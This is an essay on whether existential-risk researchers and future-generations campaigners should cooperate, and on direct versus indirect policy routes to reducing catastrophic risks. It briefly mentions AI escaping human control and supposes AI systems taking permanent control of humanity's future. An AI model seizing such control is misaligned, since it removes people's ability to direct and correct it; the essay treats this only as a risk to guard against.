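# How movements and institutions for future generations can shape catastrophic-risk policy

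## Two communities concerned with the future, and the choice they face

An organisation that wants governments to take the risk of global catastrophe seriously may have only a handful of staff and enough money for perhaps one campaign at a time, so it must decide whom to work with and what to ask for. It could press for a measure against one danger, such as stricter rules for laboratories that handle deadly viruses. Or it could ask for an official to represent people not yet born, hoping that a government with such an official would also take more care over the viruses.

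Two groups have worked on these problems for years. The existential-risk community includes the researchers, funders and advocates whose main aim is to reduce the risk of human extinction and of disasters nearly as final. The future-generations movement includes the campaigners, officials and scholars who want law and government to protect people not yet born. Some people belong to both, but the two developed largely separately and tend to ask governments for different things.

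### The risks, and what governments can do about them

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of another event that permanently and drastically reduces what humanity could become. Examples include an asteroid that kills everyone and a collapse so deep that the survivors could never rebuild. This wording follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 definition, which *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field, calls perhaps the most canonical (Beard and Torres, 2024). In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, the US Congress defined the term more narrowly, to cover only human extinction (U.S. Code, *Title 6—Domestic Security*, 2022).

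A catastrophic risk, which researchers usually call a "global catastrophic risk", is a risk of very great harm across much of the world, whether or not humanity could recover. A pandemic that killed one person in ten would qualify even if societies had recovered a generation later. Existential risks are the most extreme catastrophic risks.

The lower boundary of a global catastrophe is a matter of convention. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for the UN's disaster-reduction office and the International Science Council, collects several proposed thresholds: ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of damage, the loss of a tenth of the world's population, and the loss of a quarter. The 1918 influenza killed 100 million people on the highest estimate, which is above the first threshold but below the other two, since it was only 5.4% of the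 people then alive. Covid-19, with about 7 million deaths, falls below all three on the death toll, though upper estimates of around 20 million would put it above the first.

Risk estimates can also differ because they describe different kinds of risk. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in six, with one in ten for AI whose goals conflict with human ones, one in thirty for engineered pandemics, and one in 10,000 for volcanoes. Ord attaches large uncertainties to these figures, and critics call them subjective. The researchers Cassidy and Mani put the chance of a civilisation-threatening eruption this century as high as one in six. Part of the gap between the two volcano estimates is probably because Ord was estimating the chance of permanent ruin, while Cassidy and Mani were estimating the chance of an eruption that humanity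 might well survive.

Catastrophic-risk policy is whatever governments do about dangers on this scale. The main ones are natural or engineered pandemics, nuclear war, advanced AI that its makers cannot control, and extreme natural events such as asteroid impacts and very large eruptions. Most lists, including the one in the U.S. Code, add severe climate change.

A government can assess any of these dangers, try to prevent it, prepare for it, and respond once a disaster has begun. The 2022 Act, for instance, requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to coordinate an assessment with more than a dozen departments and agencies and report to Congress every ten years. States tried prevention when they agreed to ban the development and stockpiling of biological weapons, in a convention in force since 1975. Preparation can mean pandemic plans or sturdier power grids, and response can mean containing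 an outbreak or keeping food moving.

Sundaram and Mani summarise an analysis by Avin and colleagues (2018), who break the path from an asteroid impact to global catastrophe into three parts: nobody has the technology to stop the asteroid, dust from the impact spreads over a large area, and the loss of sunlight wrecks the world's food supply. A government could prevent the catastrophe by deflecting the asteroid or by having a way to feed people through several dark years. The ability to feed people would also help after a volcanic eruption or a nuclear war.

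Most existing arrangements deal with one hazard or class of hazard at a time. Kemp and Rhodes mapped these arrangements in 2020 and found that international law covers several of the hazards, but usually without clear means of enforcement. The weaknesses that turn a bad event into a global one, such as a fragile food system, get even less systematic attention. Even for biological weapons and nuclear war, where governance is relatively advanced, Sundaram and Mani think it is unclear whether anyone is planning for the worst scenarios.

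### The existential-risk community

This community's predecessors were scientists alarmed by their own work. Veterans of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others warned in a manifesto that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, and in 1957 scientists began meeting at the Pugwash conferences to discuss the subject. In the early 1980s Carl Sagan and four colleagues modelled "nuclear winter", in which soot from burning cities blocks the sun and harvests fail. Beard and Torres observe that these scientists generally studied one hazard at a time and traced a fairly simple chain from cause to disaster.

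Bostrom's 2002 paper grouped the hazards under one heading and argued that either a nuclear war or a badly designed superintelligent machine could deprive humanity of its whole future. In 2005 Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which closed in 2024. Much of the money for this work and many of the recruits came later from effective altruism, a movement that took shape from 2009 and tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Its members commonly rank causes by how important, tractable and neglected they are. Work on preventing extinction scored well, partly because so few people were doing it.

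Effective altruism also gave the community its best-known philosophy, longtermism. The philosopher William MacAskill describes it as the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority of our time (quoted in Lynch 2022, *DevExplains*). Sagan calculated that some 500 trillion people could yet live if humanity lasts another ten million years. A longtermist will therefore think a disaster that kills everyone is far worse than one that kills most people, by more than the difference in deaths suggests, because it also prevents all those future lives.

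Many people in the community are not longtermists, and a person can want to prevent nuclear war without having any view about the distant future. Beard and Torres, whose history stops at 2020, thought that effective altruists with longtermist convictions made up a large portion of the field's scholars and "maybe a significant majority". They also describe a newer group from disaster studies, the earth sciences and public policy, who focus less on the ethics and more on how hazards interact with weak points in global systems.

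The field is small and geographically lopsided. A search by Sundaram and Mani of one large database of academic literature found 455 documents up to 2024 that used the term "existential risk". Authors in the United States and Britain accounted for nearly two-thirds of the literature on existential and global catastrophic risk, and the reviewers knew of no institution in Asia or Africa with an explicit focus on either. (A good deal of the field's output appears in reports and online forums, so the count is certainly too low.)

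Three organisations show the range. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk is a research centre at the University of Cambridge. The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, focuses mostly on AI, making grants and lobbying in Washington, Brussels and at the United Nations. Longview Philanthropy advises large donors. Such groups usually ask governments to act on a specific hazard. *The Long View* (Cargill and John, 2021), an essay collection from Longview, includes chapters that call for heavy investment to guard against future pandemics, a bigger role for insurers in reducing climate risk, and more work on the safe development of AI.

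### The future-generations movement

Concern for future generations entered international politics well before anyone spoke of existential risk. The founders of the United Nations resolved in the preamble to its 1945 Charter "to save succeeding generations from the scourge of war", and UN officials still cite those words. When longtermism became fashionable, some of these officials told Lynch that the UN had been doing it long before it had a name, and they kept their distance from effective altruism. Campaigners also cite a much older principle of the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, Confederacy, that decisions should take into account the welfare of the seventh generation.

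The movement took its present shape from environmental politics. In 1987 the World Commission on Environment and Development, chaired by the Norwegian politician Gro Harlem Brundtland, published *Our Common Future*, usually known as the Brundtland report. The commissioners described development as sustainable if it meets people's needs today and still leaves later generations able to meet their own. They gave a political explanation for why governments fail at this: people alive now run down the planet's resources because they can get away with it, since "future generations do not vote", have no money and cannot object. The commissioners were thinking mostly about soils, forests and the atmosphere, but they also warned that even a limited nuclear war could cause a nuclear winter, so the movement's concerns included global catastrophe from early on.

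Five years later, at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments adopted the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Its third principle ties the right to development to the needs of "present and future generations". Under its fifteenth, on precaution, states should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Malta went further and proposed a "guardian" to represent the unborn, according to a January 2025 article from United Nations University, but the final text did not include one.

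The UN Secretary-General's report *Intergenerational solidarity and the needs of future generations* (2013) lists about thirty treaties and declarations that mention future generations, on subjects from whaling to tobacco, as well as the constitutions of countries including Bolivia, Germany, Kenya and Norway. According to the report, most of the treaty references are in preambles, which are not binding, and no binding international instrument at the time specifically committed states to protect future generations.

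The movement is therefore interested in institutions for future generations, which are public bodies or offices, such as a commissioner or a parliamentary committee, charged with considering the interests of future people. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner under an Act of 2015. WFM Canada's *Ensuring UN Resilience through a Special Envoy for Future Generations* explains that the Act also sets national goals and 50 indicators of progress towards them. Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993. Campaigners typically ask a government to create something similar, to write future generations into the constitution, or to examine new laws for their long-term effects. They have also asked the UN for a high commissioner or envoy. They failed in 2012 but had more success in 2024, when member states endorsed a Declaration on Future Generations.

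Here, "future generations" means people who do not yet exist. Politicians easily conflate them with children and young people, who have their own claims but can at least speak for themselves. United Nations University reports that many governments had trouble with this distinction during the 2024 negotiations.

The movement includes serving officials as well as outside campaigners. The World Future Council, a campaigning organisation, was among the groups that pushed for the UN envoy. The School of International Futures offers more practical help, including a tool governments can use to assess their own decisions. Commissioners and other office-holders have their own association, the Network of Institutions and Leaders for Future Generations.

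### The direct route and the indirect route

Whichever allies it chooses, the small organisation still has to decide what to ask for. The direct route is to seek a specific policy or body that addresses a named catastrophic risk. A campaign for public money to detect and deflect asteroids is one example. The 2022 US Act is another, although it covers several hazards.

The indirect route is to change how institutions make decisions in general, in the hope that they will then handle catastrophic risks better. A government might require a "posterity impact assessment", a written account of how a proposed law would affect future people, before legislators vote on it. The assessment would apply to laws on pensions and railways as well as pathogens. The usual argument for this route is that the underlying problem is broader than any one hazard. It is political short-termism, the tendency of governments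 to give too little weight to effects beyond the next few years.

The distinction has a precedent in effective altruism. Nick Beckstead, whose doctoral thesis set out much of the case for longtermism, distinguished between "targeted" and "broad" strategies for protecting the future. Beard and Torres quote his examples of broad strategies, which include better education, science and political systems. This category is wider than the indirect route, which concerns only political institutions.

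The existential-risk community tends to take the direct route and the future-generations movement the indirect one, but there are many exceptions. Tyler John and MacAskill, both longtermists, proposed the posterity impact assessment in an essay in the volume that Cargill and John edited. Their other proposals there were research institutions inside government, citizens' assemblies on the future, and legislative chambers for future generations. In the other direction, a youth group called Pacific Island Students Fighting Climate Change set out to get a ruling on one particular danger. Its advocacy led Vanuatu to initiate the 2023 resolution in which the UN asked the International Court of Justice what states owe to present and future generations in relation to climate change.

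The communities also talk to each other. Ord, the Welsh commissioner Sophie Howe and Alexandra Wandel of the World Future Council all advised on *Future Thinking and Future Generations* (2021), a paper for the UN Secretary-General's reform programme.

The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a think tank in Geneva, has had to make this choice itself. Its founders started it in 2021 to help the UN and similar bodies reduce global catastrophic risks. In a review of its first year, it described its vision as governments and multilateral organisations that "adequately account for the interests of future generations", and looked to effective altruists for most of the roughly $4 million it thought it could use by 2025. It has since narrowed its focus to diplomacy over the most advanced AI, according to Digital Watch's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*.

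## What the two communities share, where they differ, and what an alliance could cost

The argument for an alliance between the existential-risk community and the future-generations movement has three premises:

1. Their aims overlap enough that they often want the same policies.
2. Each has what the other lacks. The existential-risk community knows about extreme risks, while the future-generations movement has legitimacy, diplomatic access and a wide constituency.
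3. The gains from working together exceed the costs.

Whether these hold depends a good deal on what the joint campaign is about.

### Three kinds of concern for the future

People who say they care about future generations can mean different things. Some want fairness between young and old people alive today, for instance over pensions or housing prices. Some want good conditions for their descendants, such as a stable climate and working courts, and assume that there will be descendants. Others want to make sure that there will be future generations at all.

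The future-generations movement has worked mostly on the conditions in which descendants will live. When the Brundtland commissioners wrote about the needs of future generations, they assumed that those generations would exist. Taken literally, their formula gives no reason to prevent extinction, because people who never exist have no unmet needs. The commissioners can hardly have meant that, since they worried about nuclear winter, but a person could work in the movement for decades without having to think about extinction.

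Longtermists tend to put survival first for a philosophical reason. MacAskill rejects the "intuition of neutrality", the view that adding a happy person to the world is neither good nor bad in itself. Grace Clover explains this in a review of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* in the Intergenerational Justice Review's 2022 issue, *Existential and unknown risks for future generations*. If one disaster kills 99.9% of eight billion people and another kills all of them, someone who accepts neutrality thinks the second is worse mainly because it kills eight million more people. MacAskill also counts the future lives that extinction would prevent.

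The journal comes from the future-generations side. Two campaigning foundations publish it, one in Stuttgart and one in London. Its editors find Ord's definition of existential risk, as a threat to "humanity's long-term potential", too open to interpretation, since European intellectuals 800 years ago would have described that potential quite differently. They prefer a definition based on needs, under which existential risks are those that damage human systems so badly that the survivors can barely meet their basic needs. This definition fits societal collapse better than human extinction.

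### Four cases

| Case | Fairness among the living | Conditions for descendants | Survival | Common ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public debt | Central | Affected | Hardly affected | Little |
| Climate change | Affected | Central | At stake in extreme scenarios | On policy, less on priority |
| Engineered pandemic | Less important | Affected | At stake in extreme scenarios | Wide |
| Loss of human control over AI | Less important | Affected | At stake | Wide among people who believe in the danger |

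A government that borrows to pay today's pensions leaves the interest to later taxpayers. Some of those taxpayers will also own the bonds, so part of the interest is only a transfer within their generation. A campaigner for intergenerational fairness may care a great deal about this debt. An existential-risk organisation has little reason to, unless the debt bankrupts the state and leaves it unable to buy enough vaccines. The two might even take opposite sides on a strict borrowing limit, because it could also stop a government from paying for vaccine stockpiles or emergency food reserves.

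Nearly everyone in both communities wants lower greenhouse gas emissions, but they disagree about how much priority climate change should get over other problems. Ord put the chance that it causes an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in 1,000, a hundredth of his figure for AI. Tolga Soydan, who reviewed Ord's book *The Precipice* for the Intergenerational Justice Review, objects that climate change is an existential risk for everyone who will die of it or lose land and family to it. Soydan is using the term in a different sense, but many climate campaigners would probably react the same way. The two communities can also support the same policy for different reasons. MacAskill favours decarbonisation partly because the survivors of a collapse would need easily accessible fossil fuels to rebuild industry, a reason Clover expects many readers to find absurd.

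The risk of an engineered pandemic is the strongest reason for an alliance. Tighter laboratory security would protect people alive now and the society their descendants inherit, and in the worst case it might save the species. People can support it even if they think no virus could kill everyone. The movement already has some familiarity with the subject, since the Stuttgart foundation has a policy paper on pandemics and intergenerational justice by Jörg Tremmel, the journal's chief editor.

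The main disagreement about AI is factual. Anyone who cares about descendants and thinks machines could escape human control has a reason to prevent it. The first sentence of the journal's editorial lists "unaligned artificial intelligence" next to climate breakdown. Others doubt the danger or resent the attention it gets. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks opinions on AI risk into chains of reasoning, includes five speakers who thought other catastrophic threats were more important. One complaint was that elites' theatrical focus on extinction crowds out attention to more concrete harms from AI.

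*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that if the leading arguments for existential risk from AI fail, the case for longtermism may weaken too, and work on poverty, global health or climate change becomes relatively more attractive. An alliance mainly about AI would therefore be fragile if one partner doubted those arguments. But people don't need to be longtermists to worry about losing control of AI, because everyone alive today would be in danger too.

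The two definitions also reflect a disagreement about values. If AI systems took permanent control but kept people fed and housed, this could be an existential catastrophe on Ord's definition, because humanity would no longer direct its own future. The editors' definition would not count it as one, because people could still meet their basic needs.

The Welsh law advises public bodies to consider effects over 25 years, according to FARSIGHT's *Treacherous Utopia*, while longtermists talk about millions of years. This difference matters less than one might expect, because a pandemic or an AI disaster could easily happen within 25 years, which is inside both horizons.

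### Whether the moral assumptions of the field are a barrier

The overlap would be smaller than these cases suggest if existential-risk researchers relied on moral assumptions that few other people share. *Democratising Risk* (Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, 2024) argues that the field's dominant approach does rely on such assumptions. Cremer and Kemp were criticising the field from within, since they were at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk when they first posted the paper in December 2021.

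They call the approach "techno-utopian" and find three beliefs in it. Transhumanism is the view that going beyond present human biology has value. Total utilitarianism is the view that we should maximise total well-being, regardless of who has it or when. Strong longtermism, as they describe it, is the view that in some situations we ought to choose whatever we expect to be best for the long-run future.

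Cremer and Kemp think these beliefs lead to strange classifications. Bostrom counts it as an existential catastrophe if humanity never reaches "technological maturity", roughly the greatest feasible control over nature. That definition covers both a nuclear war that kills everyone and a billion years of sustainable and equitable life without major technological progress. Many people in the future-generations movement would presumably welcome the second outcome.

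Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family to which total utilitarianism belongs. They have much less evidence about the general public, and call the full set of beliefs "likely a rare view". They grant that a rare view may be correct, but worry that a small group with unusual values and support from very rich donors could decide which risks everyone else should run. Ord, for example, ranked AI as the greatest danger but recommended research on how to make advanced AI safe, when the alternatives included moratoria and surveys of citizens. Bostrom has argued that preventing the worst outcomes might require ubiquitous surveillance, which many people would consider a danger in itself.

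The best reply is that the case for preventing extinction doesn't depend on these beliefs. Suppose someone wants a population of eight billion ordinary people to continue on Earth for another 50,000 years, without posthumans or space colonies, and gives each future life 1% of the weight of a present one. If each life lasts 80 years, that is five trillion future people, who count for as much as 50 billion present ones. To this person, losing that future would still be about six times as bad as the death of everyone now alive.

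The calculation assumes that one can add up lives and that it is bad if people never come to exist. Marina Moreno, in the Intergenerational Justice Review, concludes that longtermism loses its support if one refuses to add lives up. *Eigenism* (2026) rejects counting future people and bases concern for the future on the continuation of our own pattern in those who come after us. But eight billion deaths would give nearly anyone reason enough to want to prevent extinction, and Cremer and Kemp themselves say that people with different theories of value should all be concerned about it.

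The critics have a stronger case against the parts of the definition of existential risk other than extinction. Haydn Belfield, in *Response to Phil Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, concedes many of the criticisms of Bostrom but thinks newer formulations, especially Ord's, avoid them. Ord leaves "potential" undefined and wants humanity to discuss what it should be once the world is safe. Cremer and Kemp answer that we cannot protect our potential without first deciding what it is, and that the last chapter of *The Precipice* is full of transhumanist expansion into space anyway.

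They propose studying extinction and catastrophe separately from the question of which futures are worth having, and Johannes Kattan endorses this in the Intergenerational Justice Review. Partners in an alliance can therefore campaign against mass death and extinction without appealing to humanity's potential.

### What each side could bring

The journal's editors write that in their own field, research on intergenerational justice, "the connection to the risk literature is rarely made". The Stuttgart foundation therefore devoted its essay prize to existential risk, and the journal filled a double issue with the results.

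Kattan's article on nuclear war shows what such knowledge can add. A typical Russian warhead has 27 times the explosive yield of the Nagasaki bomb but destroys only nine times the area, because much of the extra energy goes upwards. Each side would also aim several warheads at the same missile silo, and might not attack South America, Africa or Australia. Kattan expects nuclear winter to cause most deaths, but still concludes that the species would probably survive. Officials need this kind of analysis to decide between preventing a war and preparing to feed the survivors.

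The expertise is uneven, though. Cremer and Kemp say that existential-risk researchers too often take one hazard and ask whether it could kill everyone. Specialists in climate science and disaster reduction study how a hazard interacts with exposed populations, weak infrastructure and badly chosen responses. Because the future-generations movement has its roots in sustainable development, it may have better contacts among these specialists than the existential-risk community does.

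The best evidence on the existential-risk side comes from *Existential Advocacy* (2024), for which John Bliss, a law professor at the University of Denver, interviewed 53 people who do legal and political work on existential risk. Bliss also observed the Legal Priorities Project, an organisation that students and a visiting professor founded at Harvard Law School in 2020. These advocates think of future people as essentially their clients. Some see themselves as part of the civil rights tradition, giving a voice to people who have none.

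Other interviewees doubted that anyone can represent people who cannot say what they want. They responded by assuming that future people will want their basic needs met and by trying to avoid irreversible choices. The future-generations movement could accept both approaches. Most interviewees were also sceptical of strong longtermism, so the people in the field who lobby may be easier partners than readers of its best-known books would expect.

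They can also use existing law. Bliss cites a count of 81 national constitutions that refer to future generations. In 2021 the German Constitutional Court struck down a climate law, citing a duty of care towards future generations, but a court might treat a small chance of a terrible pandemic quite differently. Some interviewees worried that judges, who mostly have no training in quantitative subjects, would struggle with arguments based on probability.

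These advocates lack a wide constituency. In a 2020 survey of effective altruists, about 70% were male, 76% were white, and the median age was 27. Interviewees told Bliss that some diplomats from the Global South resisted proposals on existential risk, partly because they distrusted the countries where the ideas came from and partly because the proposals seemed to take attention from their own people's problems.

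Views on longtermism can shift. One interviewee ran an eleven-week course for about sixty law students in Nairobi, some of whom at first found longtermism "almost ridiculous" compared with poverty, hunger and corruption. By the end, the group rated people in the far future as the most deserving cause. This is weak evidence, because the interviewee also ran the survey of the students' views.

The future-generations movement has treaties, commissioners and decades of contacts at the UN, where some officials have kept their distance from effective altruism. Its commissioners, like effective altruists, get no instructions from the unborn people they claim to speak for, but they at least hold office under laws that elected politicians passed.

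The existential-risk community also needs introductions to policymakers less than it once did. Cremer and Kemp note that British prime minister Boris Johnson cited Ord, and the US Congress has written existential risk into law. A partner with diplomatic standing would probably help more at the UN, where a proposal needs support from many governments, than in London or Washington.

The partners would also have to tolerate each other's habits. The Legal Priorities Project debated at length whether to comment on the UN Declaration on Future Generations, asking what difference its comments would make and what else its staff could do with the time. Bliss admires this discipline but observes that it is almost the exact opposite of the strong emotion, shared identity and confident claims that hold a broad movement together. One interviewee said talking to policymakers meant speaking "a different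 dialect".

### Dilution, capture and damage by association

Most of the people Bliss interviewed feared that if they built a mass movement on strong feelings, it would drift towards smaller and nearer dangers. A shared agenda can dilute the focus on catastrophic risk from the start. According to FARSIGHT, safeguarding the future in the UN Secretary-General's *Our Common Agenda* means a healthy planet, strong institutions, health and social protection, education and work, and preparedness. Catastrophic risk falls mostly under preparedness, so an existential-risk group that joined a coalition behind the full list could spend most of its time on the other goals. Environmental campaigners run the opposite risk, that journalists might want to hear only about killer robots and not about issues such as rivers.

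Capture is a danger mainly for the future-generations side, because the existential-risk side has more money. Bliss estimates that donors' commitments to effective altruism, in which existential risk is a leading cause, probably still exceed $10 billion. A partner with a fraction of that could pay for the researchers, the conferences and the final report, and would then have a large say in what the report recommends, even if everyone acted in good faith.

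*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that in longtermist thinking, concentrated wealth and power are essential for steering civilisation, and that venture capitalists can use this thinking to present extreme risk-taking as an ethical duty.

These critics describe a general danger but do not document a case of donors changing a future-generations body's agenda. The nearest example is perhaps the Simon Institute, which sought most of its money from effective altruists and later moved from future generations to AI diplomacy. It may have moved only because it concluded that it could do more good there.

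Damage by association has already happened. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had pledged much of a fortune once worth $29 billion to reducing existential risk. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Journalists and academics ridiculed existential risk as a billionaire's fantasy. Bliss considers that picture "deeply inaccurate", but it can still do harm.

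The scandal also came close to work on institutions for future generations. FTX's charitable fund had committed $15 million to Longview, whose essay collection had included proposals for such institutions. The figure comes from Alice Crary's *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), probably the fiercest of the philosophical attacks.

Crary, a philosopher at the New School in New York, regards FTX as a side issue and thinks longtermism would be corrupt even if all its donors obeyed the law. Crary argues that longtermists add up well-being from a detached point of view, and so cannot see injustices that only make sense given their history. Crary also argues that their focus on extinction leads them to treat disasters that leave some survivors as less urgent, and cites MacAskill's "best guess" that some people would survive fifteen degrees of warming. Climate change is already killing and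 uprooting people, Crary points out, with racialised and Indigenous groups suffering most. In Crary's view, longtermists succeed with the very rich because they look for remedies within the existing economy, and they take credit for a concern with the future that environmental and anti-racist movements had long before them.

This last charge would matter most to a future-generations campaigner, who might fairly resent newcomers saying that the future has been neglected. A narrower agreement would not satisfy Crary, who thinks longtermism would be a poor guide to helping future people even without its emphasis on extinction. *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, an essay on the website of the green philosopher Rupert Read, makes an equally basic objection, that even moderate longtermists think the right response to anything valuable is to maximise it.

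The best reply to Crary is that putting one risk first does not mean being indifferent to the others. Somebody who works on pandemics because few other people do is not asking climate campaigners to stop. According to Clover, who is not a longtermist, MacAskill uses decarbonisation as the benchmark for all longtermist action. Bliss notes that effective altruists have spent more on global health and poverty than on any other cause. Anders Sandberg, a longtermist who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute until it closed, tells FARSIGHT that it makes sense to hedge moral bets by dividing effort among the things that seem to matter. He also thinks critics should look at what people propose, since one can make any ideal sound dangerous by taking it to its extreme. *Response to recent criticisms of longtermism* similarly faults critics for overlooking how much longtermists differ from one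 another.

These replies answer the charge of indifference fairly well but are weaker on Crary's point about economic structures. Clover noticed the same omission in MacAskill, who calls the effect of climate change on poor countries a "colossal injustice" but suggests no global reform to correct it. Some longtermists accept part of the criticism. *Noticing the skulls, longtermism edition*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, acknowledges the movement's gender and racial imbalance and invites critics to talk.

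An alliance would put the future-generations movement's reputation at more risk than the existential-risk community's. Émile Torres, who co-wrote a history of the existential-risk field with Beard and is now among its harshest critics, thinks true believers could use longtermism to justify violence. Sandberg says he has never met a longtermist who condones it. But Torres also tells FARSIGHT that positive images of the future are important, and that people can embrace long-term thinking through piecemeal change without wanting to fill space with digital beings. So the future-generations movement has a good name even with people who detest longtermism, and it could lose some of that goodwill by taking longtermist money or sharing a platform with longtermists. The existential-risk community has less of a reputation to lose, but many of its advocates fear that a broader movement would make their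 issue partisan.

The two communities could avoid most of these drawbacks by agreeing to support a single measure, such as a law on laboratory safety, while keeping their own funding and names. They would not need a shared philosophy, and they could part once the law had passed. A permanent coalition for the future in general would be much harder to keep together, because its members would eventually have to choose whether to prioritize public debt, climate change or AI.

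## Direct and indirect routes to influence

A law on laboratory safety could make an engineered pandemic less likely by changing what laboratories may do. A commissioner for future generations could also reduce the risk, but would first have to take an interest in laboratories and then persuade a minister to propose such a law.

The direct and indirect routes are two ends of a scale. The law is near the direct end, the commissioner is near the indirect end, and many real proposals fall in between.

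### A scale of directness

One way to measure how direct a proposal is would be to count the decisions that other people must still make between the campaign's success and a fall in the risk. A more direct proposal leaves fewer of these decisions.

The number of causal steps between a proposal and its effect doesn't measure how many dangers the proposal could help with. EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions*, a reference page on effective altruism's main discussion site, distinguishes the number of causal steps from the number of causal paths. Handing out mosquito nets saves lives along one path with three steps: somebody distributes the net, somebody hangs it up, and it keeps the mosquitoes off. Promoting peace could reduce existential risk along countless paths, all of them long. A few measures, such as emergency food reserves, have many short paths.

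It is hard to say what counts as a step. Wiblin (2015), in *What is a broad intervention and what is a narrow intervention?*, suggests counting only events that are less than 99% likely, but admits that this is still somewhat arbitrary because one can lump several events together. So the table below gives only a rough order, from most to least direct.

| Measure | What must still happen after the government adopts it | Dangers it could affect |
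|---|---|---|
| DNA-synthesis screening rule | Suppliers comply and refuse dangerous orders | Engineered pandemics |
| National risk register | Ministers pay for prevention or preparation, and agencies do the work | Those on the register |
| Impact assessment for future people | A relevant bill comes up, the assessors notice the risk, legislators amend the bill, and agencies enforce it | Those that new laws touch |
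| Commissioner for future generations | The commissioner takes up the risk, ministers accept the advice, and agencies act on it | Those the commissioner chooses |
| Voting reform | Different politicians win, or the same ones face different incentives; they then make better policy on the risk, and agencies carry it out | Potentially all |

A screening rule would require companies that sell custom-made DNA to check who is buying it and whether the order contains part of a dangerous pathogen. A risk register is an official list of the worst dangers a country faces, with estimates of how likely and how harmful each one is. It is a fairly direct route to influence because it names catastrophic risks, but a government can list a danger and then do very little about it. Even real preparation may achieve less than expected. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, notes in its *Longtermist institutional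 reform report* that Britain was reputed to be one of the best-prepared countries before Covid-19 but then did less well than people had hoped.

Whether the impact assessment ranks above the commissioner in the table depends on how each is designed. An assessment would happen automatically, but only once somebody had written a bill. A commissioner could raise a danger that no bill mentions, but could also spend a whole term on other issues, such as rivers and schools. If the law creating the post listed pandemics among its duties, the commissioner would move up the table, next to the risk register.

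A plan with many paths to success can still fail at the start. Wiblin observes that most plans combine narrow and broad stages. A campaign to change education policy, for example, has to get a new law passed before its effects can spread. Likewise, a commissioner could do good in dozens of ways, but only if parliament votes to create the post.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, in a comment on Wiblin's post, is most suspicious of plans that are both indirect and narrow, because a mistake about any one step can ruin the whole plan. Campaigning for a commissioner solely to get a DNA-screening rule would be one example. He also thinks direct, narrow plans should normally have to meet a higher standard of proof, because evidence about them is easier to find. For example, asking DNA suppliers whether they would comply with a rule is easier than finding out how a voting system affects pandemic policy.

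### Broad and targeted ways of shaping the future

Beckstead's (2013) distinction between broad and targeted strategies predates this scale and measures something slightly different. His doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, describes broad approaches as relying on unforeseeable benefits from "ripple effects", and targeted approaches as aiming at specific effects or a fairly narrow class of ripples. Preventing an asteroid impact is very targeted, improving education for talented young people is very broad, and teaching children to be good stewards of the future is somewhere between them.

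The distinction therefore depends on how far one can foresee the benefits, while the scale of directness measures how many decisions lie between an action and its benefits. The two usually go together, because the outcome of a long chain of decisions is hard to foresee.

Beckstead thought the right approach depended on what one wanted to change. He used "trajectory" for the overall course of the world's development, including its wealth, technology, culture and happiness. Preventing an existential catastrophe would change the trajectory enormously, while giving the next generation slightly better moral values might change it a little. For existential risks, he thought it reasonable to ask in detail which are largest and how to reduce each one. He was less keen on specific guesses about smaller changes. Anyone could see that the US Constitution would matter for a long time, he wrote, but would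 have found it hard to say in advance which measures to press for. Broad strategies therefore seemed more promising to him for making these smaller improvements.

Beckstead's thesis therefore gives less support to the indirect route than its praise of broad strategies might suggest. An organisation that aims only to prevent catastrophes has a list of dangers it can study. But Beckstead also said that nobody knew how broad or targeted the best opportunities were. His talk that year, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, contrasted work on specific pivotal challenges with work on humanity's capacity to meet whatever challenges arise.

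History seems to support building capacity. Beckstead imagines somebody in 1500 who reads about a telephone in a novel and wants future people to have good long-distance communication. Drafting telephone designs would be useless, and becoming a teacher might help a little. The essayist Gwern Branwen imagines someone in England in the same year who wants to save humanity from destruction. That person would probably spend a lifetime researching the Devil and the Apocalypse.

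Ord replies that the comparison is misleading because most of today's existential risk comes from technologies developed since about the middle of the twentieth century. We know what a nuclear weapon is, so we can do something specific about it. This is a good answer for dangers that already exist or that researchers can describe, but not for a danger nobody has thought of, for which general capacity may be the only protection.

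### Ord's argument about broad goals

In *The Precipice*, Ord argues more generally against the indirect route. Even if better education would make existential catastrophe less likely, someone who wants to prevent catastrophe should not necessarily work on education. Goals that people already value for ordinary reasons probably get far more resources than direct work on existential risk. Ord expects only a handful of such goals to compete with the best direct work.

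According to the EA Forum page, he estimates that broad work receives tens of thousands of times as much funding as targeted work. Extra money tends to do less good where there is already a lot of it. For example, if the value of an extra dollar were inversely proportional to what others had already spent, a goal with 10,000 times the funding would have to be 10,000 times as valuable at equal funding for the next dollar to do as much good. People can therefore disagree widely about the merits of education or economic growth and still conclude that they should work on pandemics.

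Preventing war between great powers is probably one of the exceptions. Ord has suggested that removing the danger of such a war might eliminate as much as a tenth of the century's existential risk. He estimates the total risk at one in six, so a tenth of it would be more than a percentage point, which is larger than his estimates for many individual hazards. This shows only how much is at stake, and a small organisation would still need some way of making a great-power war less likely.

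### Founders Pledge's classification, and a reply to Ord

Ord's point about resources applies to some indirect measures much better than to others. Founders Pledge's *Medium Investigation*, based on about fifteen days of research into democratic and institutional reform, provides a useful way to sort them. It is undated, but according to its notes, its two investigators consulted their sources in December 2020 and January 2021.

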